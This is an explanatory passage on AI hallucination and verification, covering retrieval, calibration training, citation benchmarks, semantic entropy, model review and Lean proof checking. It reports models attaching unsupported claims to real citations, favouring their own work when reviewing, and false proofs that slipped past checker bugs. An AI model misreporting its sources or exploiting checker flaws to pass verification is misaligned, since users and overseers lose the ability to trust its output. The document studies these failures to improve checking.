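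If the assistant does search, the model writes a query. A query that leaves out "Scotland" may return pages about England, where the rules differ. The search software then ranks the available passages. Many systems convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This finds pages on the right topic even if they use different words from the query, but a page with last year's rules may rank as high as one with the current rules.

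Next, the software places the top passages in the model's context. If it has cut a document into pieces, a rule may be in one piece and an important exception in another. Adding more text has limited benefits. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions that the passages could answer, and that raising it further to 10,000 added almost nothing. Longer contexts also make a model more likely to overlook the relevant sentence.

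The model then writes the answer. It may misread a passage, join two facts that don't belong together, or override the document with stored knowledge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a public leaderboard for this step, which the company Vectara has run since 2023. It measures how faithfully models summarise documents and answer questions from them. A model could score very well on this test and still misinform the tenant if the search had found only English pages.

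Finally, the model generates citations as text, so it can cite a retrieved page for a sentence it doesn't support, or invent a page. A program can block invented pages by allowing only citations of retrieved ones, but this doesn't ensure that the cited page supports the sentence.

### Passages that don't contain the answer

Joren and colleagues wanted to separate errors in search from errors in reading. They call the retrieved passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage says he took a train from Paris to Marseille. A false document can be sufficient too, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true. A system in use has no answer key to check it against.

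Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled passages as sufficient or insufficient to answer a question, and its labels matched human ones on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It then labeled the passages in three sets of questions. In one set, Musique, each question requires combining two to four facts. Each question comes with 20 passages, but Gemini labeled them insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

Adding passages made the models more accurate but less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is welcome, because the passages let the models answer questions they couldn't answer before. But when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts.

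Retrieval can increase the number of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose an assistant without search answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 50. With search, it answers 65 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstains on 10. The share of its answers that are right rises from 60% to 72%, but users receive five more false answers, and these may come with citations.

Better search wouldn't remove all of these errors. Even when the passages contained enough information to answer the question, the models Joren and colleagues tested usually answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Some of the apparent errors came from passages that contradicted the answer key, and others from models that had all the facts but combined them wrongly.

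Having models abstain whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many right answers. The leading models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient passages. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. In other cases, the passages supplied one fact the model lacked, and its training supplied the rest.

Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict how likely each answer was to be wrong, and withheld answers above a chosen level of risk. This increased the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The method didn't help Gemma 27B on Musique, where the model answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly. The researchers also trained models on examples with the answer "I don't know", but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they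 abstained.

These models are now old, and newer ones may abstain more readily. Joren and colleagues suspect that any added text, relevant or not, makes a model more confident, though they didn't test this directly.

### Search raises confidence and code lowers it

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how tools change the confidence a model states. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained with rewards to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They compared average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so that differences in question difficulty couldn't explain the result. The table shows this confidence, with accuracy on the whole test in brackets.

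| Tool and test | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% (15.5%) | 90% (34.3%) | 95% (43.1%) |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% (18.7%) | 91% (22.4%) | 97% (27.4%) |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 97% (12.2%) | 92% (4.4%) | 87% (18.2%) |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 97% (15.7%) | 90% (5.8%) | 88% (19.8%) |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97% (63.4%) | 91% (48.6%) | 89% (77.0%) |

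Search made the model more accurate but also surer of its remaining errors. Code made it less sure of them.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns some pages, whether or not they answer the question. Those pages usually share words with the query, and the model may take their presence as support for its answer. The researchers also suggest that the act of searching itself raises the model's confidence.

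This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Each tool was tested on a different subject, and confidence in mathematics started at 97%, so it had little room to rise. Code also left the model badly overconfident, with a calibration error still about 0.69 on both AIME tests after ordinary training in tool use. When the researchers only prompted the model to use code on MATH-500, its accuracy fell by 15 points while its confidence in wrong answers fell by only 6. The comparison also covers only one small model.

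A fairer test would keep the questions the same and change only the feedback. For instance, a sufficiency checker like the one Joren and colleagues built could flag when none of the pages contains an answer. If Xuan and colleagues are right, that message should lower the agent's confidence as an error message does.

### Training search agents to report doubt

As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a new reward for stated confidence. For a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, the agent receives

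right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²)

wrong answer: −β₂*q*²

If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, this reward is β times the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used, plus one point for a right answer. The agent still does best by stating its true chance of being right.

The extra point matters most on hard questions. If an agent raises its chance of being right from 0% to 10% and reports its confidence accurately in both cases, it gains an average of only 0.01 under the earlier reward, compared with 0.11 with the extra point and β = 1. The earlier reward therefore gives a weak agent little incentive to keep trying rather than state 0% confidence. The table compares the two rewards with ordinary training for Qwen2.5-3B. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its training included Natural Questions but not SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA.

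| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Natural Questions | Earlier calibration reward | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Natural Questions | With extra point | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Ordinary | 34.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Earlier calibration reward | 21.2% | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| SimpleQA Verified | With extra point | 36.6% | 0.19 | 0.76 |

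The earlier reward produced the best calibration but cut the agent's accuracy on Natural Questions by nearly half. Such a large drop isn't inevitable, since the same reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only about one point in earlier experiments by Damani and colleagues. With the extra reward point, the agent kept its accuracy, and its calibration error fell by more than 40% on the first test and by about two thirds on the second. An error of 0.30 is still large, and the researchers tested no agent above 7 billion parameters.

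Better search may help as much as better training. When Xuan and colleagues replaced the old copy of Wikipedia with live web results, the same 3B agent answered 76% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. At that accuracy, even an agent that always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration error of only 0.24. Live search thus reduces overconfidence mainly by making more of the agent's confident answers correct. It doesn't necessarily help the agent recognise its remaining errors. With live results, the new reward raised the 3B agent's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.82 but lowered a 4B agent's from 0.83 to 0.77.

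### Hard questions and required citations

On well-documented subjects, models with current search tools make few errors. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with browsing on FActScore, a test based on biographies. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because tests like this had become too easy to reveal much about the best models.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another language model reads each conversation and generates two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims. The graders check individual claims in every area except programming, where citations are less common.

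A program grades each answer by extracting the claims and searching for each cited source. It reads the full text, including PDF files, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming answers, the program looks for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds any. The table shows the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested in every subject both with and without web search.

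| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking: without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5: without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Even the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, failed about 30% of the time. A true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a failure, so this rate is not the share of its claims that were false, and the test is much stricter than FActScore. The models without search had to cite sources from memory, so their high failure rates partly reflect how hard it is to recall references.

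Search did not lower the rate for GPT-5.2 on legal questions or for Opus on programming. Both rates rose by two or three points, but each legal rate is based on about 1,500 claims and each programming rate on about 600 responses, so increases this small could easily be due to chance. On legal questions, the effort setting mattered more than search. GPT-5.2's rate without search fell from 33.5% at medium effort to 25.7% at high effort.

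Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates generally rose from turn to turn in the subjects that required citations but fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up requests there became narrower.

### Invented references and real ones that don't fit

These rates reflect two different failures. A model may cite a source that doesn't exist or get a real source's details wrong. It may also cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. One model, for example, correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper limits the test to questions whose answers don't change over time.

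Fan and colleagues reported both failures for research questions. Some claims fail both checks, so the share of claims with a sound reference that doesn't support them is the overall failure rate minus the share with a faulty reference.

| Model | Faulty reference: without → with search | Sound reference, unsupported claim: without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 47.2% → 46.2% |
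| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 45.4% → 22.6% |

Search removed most of the faulty references for both models. But GPT-5.2 attached unsupported claims to real papers almost as often as it did without search, so nearly all its improvement came from better references. When the models had search, a reader who checked only whether each cited paper existed as described would have caught about one in eight of GPT-5.2's failures and about one in four of Opus's.

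The likely reason is that the models often hadn't read what they cited. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. They could see only a title or a short extract, which was enough to write a correct reference but not to check a detail. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this explains why Claude's claims had better support. If so, an agent that can open PDFs should do considerably better, even with the same model.

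The grader makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims, its verdicts matched the joint verdict of two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the reference was sound and 88% of the time on whether the reference supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time. The grader is accurate enough to show a fall from 45% to 23%, but not to rank models a few points apart. The annotators needed about ten hours to check the claims because they had to understand the papers first, and few users will check an answer this carefully.

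### Legal research tools and daily fact checks

Lawyers can buy research tools that search collections of real cases and statutes instead of the open web. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools did better than GPT-4 without a legal database. The versions tested are now about two years old, and newer ones may be better.

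A database of real cases protects a lawyer from invented ones like those in the brief that Judge Castel received, but it gives less protection against misreading. The model can still rely on a case that a later court has overruled, or report a losing party's argument as the court's decision. These errors may be harder to catch than an invented case because the citation leads to a real document.

The public mostly uses general chatbots and often asks them about rules that change. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, describes a test of several leading chatbots by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its staff asked the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and balance. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter identification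 and support for asylum seekers.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several treated the whole United Kingdom as having the same rules when they differ between its four nations, as in the example of the Scottish tenant. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a few cases, and one stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

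An answer that is wrong one day and right the next could have several causes. The search may have returned different pages, the company may have updated the model, or the model may have sampled different tokens from the same probabilities. A developer can't tell which from the answers alone, but could save the retrieved pages and rerun the model on them. If the answer still varies, the problem is in how the model generates it, and if it doesn't, the search or an update is the more likely cause.

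If an outdated page always ranks first, asking the same question every day produces the same wrong answer, so repetition doesn't expose the error. Full Fact could detect such errors because its staff had researched benchmark answers. A user who asks once can't see whether the answer varies and has no benchmark to check it against.

### When a search helps and when it only adds a citation

Retrieval works best when some page states the answer directly, the search finds that page, and the model reads the relevant passage in full. This is why it reduces errors so well on biographies and short factual questions. It also suits arbitrary facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, because a model can't work them out by reasoning but can find them in a single document.

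Retrieval reduces confabulation much less when the answer depends on details deep in a document the model hasn't opened, or on several facts of which the search found only some. The model may then fill in the rest with whatever seems probable, as it would without a search, and cite the most closely related page. The citation makes the confabulated claim look as if someone has checked it. Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that the model will also state higher confidence, so readers can't rely on either the citation or the confidence figure to spot the error.

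Developers can make such claims easier to catch by requiring an exact quotation with each citation. A program can then check whether the quoted words appear on the retrieved page, which exposes invented quotations and takes little computation. It is harder to check whether the words support the claim. For example, the Scottish tenant's assistant could accurately quote a page about English law and still give the wrong notice period.

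## Verification outside the model

A check is external if its result depends on something other than the model's judgement. For example, a program that searches a web page for a quotation gives the same result no matter how sure the model was that the words were there. Many checks are only partly external. The table starts with the check that depends most on the model that made the claim.

| Check | What decides the result | An error it can miss |
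|---|---|---|
| Rereading the answer | The same model, with its answer in view | A fact it has learned wrongly |
| Resampling | Agreement among the model's own fresh answers | A mistake it repeats every time |
| Review by another model | The other model's knowledge and judgement | A misconception both learned from the same text |
| Searching for evidence | Documents, and a model's reading of them | A mistake that many pages copied |
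| Running code | What the program does on the inputs tried | A fault on an input nobody tried |
| Proof checker | Fixed rules of logic | A formal statement that differs from the intended claim |

### A hundred claims and two checkers

Suppose an agent writes a report with 100 claims, 20 of which are false. A checker accepts 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. It accepts 76 true claims and 2 false ones, so 2.6% of the accepted claims are false. It also rejects 4 true claims.

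A second checker shares the author's blind spots. It also accepts 95% of the true claims, but it accepts 80% of the false ones. It passes 76 true claims and 16 false ones, so 17% of the accepted claims are false, hardly better than the 20% in the unchecked report. Odds show why:

odds that an accepted claim is false = odds before the check × (share of false claims accepted ÷ share of true claims accepted)

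The odds before the check are 1 to 4. The first checker multiplies them by 0.11 and the second by 0.84. A checker that accepted 95% of true claims and 95% of false claims would multiply them by 1, leaving them unchanged.

Adding another checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. If a second checker had the same error rates as the first but erred independently, about 72 true claims and 0.2 false ones would pass both, lowering the false share to 0.3%. If the second always repeated the first one's verdicts, the share would stay at 2.6%.

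Checkers need to be much stricter when an agent keeps trying until something passes. If only one attempt in 50 is right, and the checker accepts every right attempt and 1% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts it passes 20 right ones and about 10 wrong ones, so about a third of what it accepts is wrong. If the checker never accepted a wrong attempt, the agent's low success rate would only slow it down, to about 50 attempts per success.

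### Rereading an answer

In 2023 and 2024, researchers disagreed about whether a model could improve an answer by rereading it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that revision often made their answers worse. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that models also did worse after a user challenged their answers. A model that drops a correct answer because a user questioned it is treating the question as evidence of a mistake. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) cites other researchers who found that models couldn't reliably locate mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

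*Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Its method hides a number or name given in the problem and has the model infer it from the proposed answer. If the result doesn't match the original, the model tries again. The problems were short, averaging about 52 words, and most answers were numbers or names.

Rereading also takes computation that a developer could use in other ways, so Huang and colleagues recommend comparing it with methods that generate several answers and, for example, choose the most common one.

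Recent reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes as they work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* contains excerpts from the reasoning of Claude agents that wrote a computer-checked proof in August 2026. At 5:51 pm on the last day, one agent cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side of an equation, where the step wasn't valid. It noticed the mistake and redid the calculation. At 8:25 pm, only after a different agent had objected, an agent discovered that it had approved another statement by making the same kind of mistake. Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they can't show how often self-correction succeeds.

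Both mistakes were in derivations, which contain the information needed to expose them. Rereading an invented birthday doesn't expose the error, because the model has nothing new to compare the date with.

### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer if asked again. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method samples several answers to one question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then calculates

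semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(meaning) × ln *p*(meaning)

where *p*(meaning) is the share of answers in a group, or the total probability that the model gives to them. The table shows invented examples with ten answers each.

| Question | Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra ten times, in four wordings | 0 |
| Target of sotorasib | KRAS G12C six times, G12D four times | 0.67 |
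| Birthday of an obscure chemist | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| Subject of a common misconception | The same wrong answer ten times | 0 |

Without the grouping, the four wordings of "Canberra" would look like uncertainty. The last row scores the same as the first because the formula measures only disagreement, and a misconception that the model always repeats produces none.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for identifying wrong answers was 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, reached 0.69. Asking the model whether its answer was true, the method Kadavath and colleagues had studied, reached 0.70. A probe trained on the model's activations reached 0.69 and did worse on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on, while semantic entropy needs no training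 examples. The researchers counted every wrong answer, including those a model repeats consistently, so semantic entropy probably does better than 0.79 on arbitrary guesses alone.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a regenerated sentence may cover another topic. The researchers extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and had a model write questions answered by each claim. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim. This method was better at detecting false claims than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

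The method can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, it put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in hospitals. The gate could be useful for stopping answers that change from run to run, but a low entropy score shouldn't be enough to approve a drug dose.

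An agent also has to resample from a point before the possible error. If its notes falsely state that a customer file contains no duplicates, ten new answers based on those notes will probably agree with each other. This may be one reason Chakrabarti found lower semantic entropy for unsupported claims that followed other unsupported claims.

### Review by another model

A different model may have information that the answering model lacks, and it hasn't just written an argument for the answer. But models are trained on much of the same text, so they repeat many of the same misconceptions. When three models forecast whether coding attempts would succeed before the work began, most of their unanimous forecasts were wrong.

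A model acting as reviewer may also favour its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. A program that has one of these models choose between the model's draft and a person's could therefore discard the better one. However, Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code patches above its own in the earlier study of overconfidence.

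The reviewer's method matters as well as which model it is. Prompting a reviewer to look for bugs helped with some models' patches. In the Fermat project, one Claude agent approved a lemma that was false as written. According to Anthropic, another Claude agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. A calculation can contradict a reviewer's expectations where rereading an argument might not.

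### Checking claims one at a time

A biography may contain thirty correct facts and three invented ones, so a single verdict on the whole text isn't very informative. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into short statements with one fact each and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves passages and has a language model judge each statement. The automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human ones.

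A small error in the overall score can hide larger errors on individual claims. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and a checker rejects 6 of the true claims and accepts 6 of the 40 false ones. It reports a score of 60%, which is correct, but 12 of its verdicts are wrong and 10% of the claims it accepts are false. Such a checker may be good enough for ranking models, but not for deciding which sentences to publish.

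SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues presented in 2024, checks facts against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into facts and rewrites each to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It then runs several searches for each fact and decides whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE agreed with paid human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. This suggests that SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all facts (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus any on which it and the annotators made the same mistake. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators.

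Both methods measure whether the stated facts have support, and neither penalises a text for leaving out an important one. A biography that states only two facts can get a perfect FActScore if both are supported. Both methods also depend on a model to read the evidence, and misreading is a common source of error in retrieval. Web pages may not contain evidence for claims about a user's private files or an agent's own actions, so a checker has to compare those claims with the files or the log.

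### Running the code

When an agent runs a test, the result depends on what the program does. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote considerably better code when they received the results of running it. Running the code gave the models information that rereading it had not.

A test covers only the inputs that someone chose. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 have a 5% chance. Real tests are rarely random. If an agent writes a function without accounting for negative numbers, it will probably leave them out of its tests too, and running those tests will then miss the error even though the check happens outside the model.

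The tests may also check for the wrong requirement. Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the agent's code and tests both count from the date of purchase. All the tests would pass, and so would more tests of the same kind. Ye and colleagues found that a fix can repair the reported bug and still fail other tests. Tests written by someone else from the original requirement are more likely to reveal such faults, if the agent can't edit them.

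### Proofs that a computer checks

Tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, while a formal proof covers every case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A comparatively small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules, however persuasive the accompanying explanation is.

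Verification outside the model allows agents that make many mistakes to produce a reliable result. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded with a platform called Prove2Me, which tracks the statements still to be proved and how they depend on each other.

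The agents then took 11 days to write about 13 million lines of Lean. People occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. These reviews saved time, but the result was reliable because of the kernel, which should have rejected every attempted proof of any false statement the reviews missed.

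Prove2Me compiled each proof separately and took the statements that proof relied on as given. When the platform marked the whole theorem as proved, a team member asked whether it was now formalized. A Claude agent replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. According to Anthropic, that build would have failed if the theorem had relied on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones or on "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. A separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and a second kernel, nanoda, accepted every step.

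Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Formalizing the proof with a checker that doesn't depend on the author's judgement also exposed human mistakes in the published work. Most were minor, but 34 departures from the record were noteworthy. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and prove the theorem another way.

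Checking proofs of this size takes substantial computing power. A clean build of the Fermat proof takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

### Faults in the checker

Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove any statement. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a second checker, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had just fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

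In this case, a copied checker added no protection against the bug. The independent checker did, because a false proof needed a second flaw to pass it, but a program that searches for proofs may find two flaws together by chance. Lean (2026) fixed the kernel within days and advised users who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

Another false proof relied on a bug outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large starting position, the function's mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text wasn't empty, a contradiction from which any statement follows. Lean displayed the usual marks of success, but a command that lists a proof's axioms showed one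 beyond the standard three, which assumes the compiler is correct. The Fermat build allows only the standard three, so it would have rejected this proof.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. The compiler that turns the new kernel into a running program could still have bugs, so the developers also translated the kernel into another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

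### Whether the statement means what was intended

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement expresses what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The statement covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

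A formal statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a faulty version using Lean's subtraction for natural numbers, which stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 is 0. As a result, the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. Testing the statement on 20 revealed the fault, because 3 + 3 is not 20.

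A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture.

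How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. The final statement of the Fermat proof is one line and uses only definitions from Mathlib, the standard library that mathematicians have checked, so a mistaken definition elsewhere in the 13 million lines couldn't change what it means. The classification of finite simple groups has to define the groups on its list, and those definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing, because the theorem would be false if one were. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which could make the theorem easier to prove.

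Even when Lean accepts a proof of the correct statement, the accompanying written argument may be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the two don't correspond. An AI system translating an argument into Lean can replace a faulty step with one that works. The theorem is then proved, but people who read the written version may still learn the faulty step.

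Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. People can still compare a particular statement with its formal version, which is usually much shorter than the proof.
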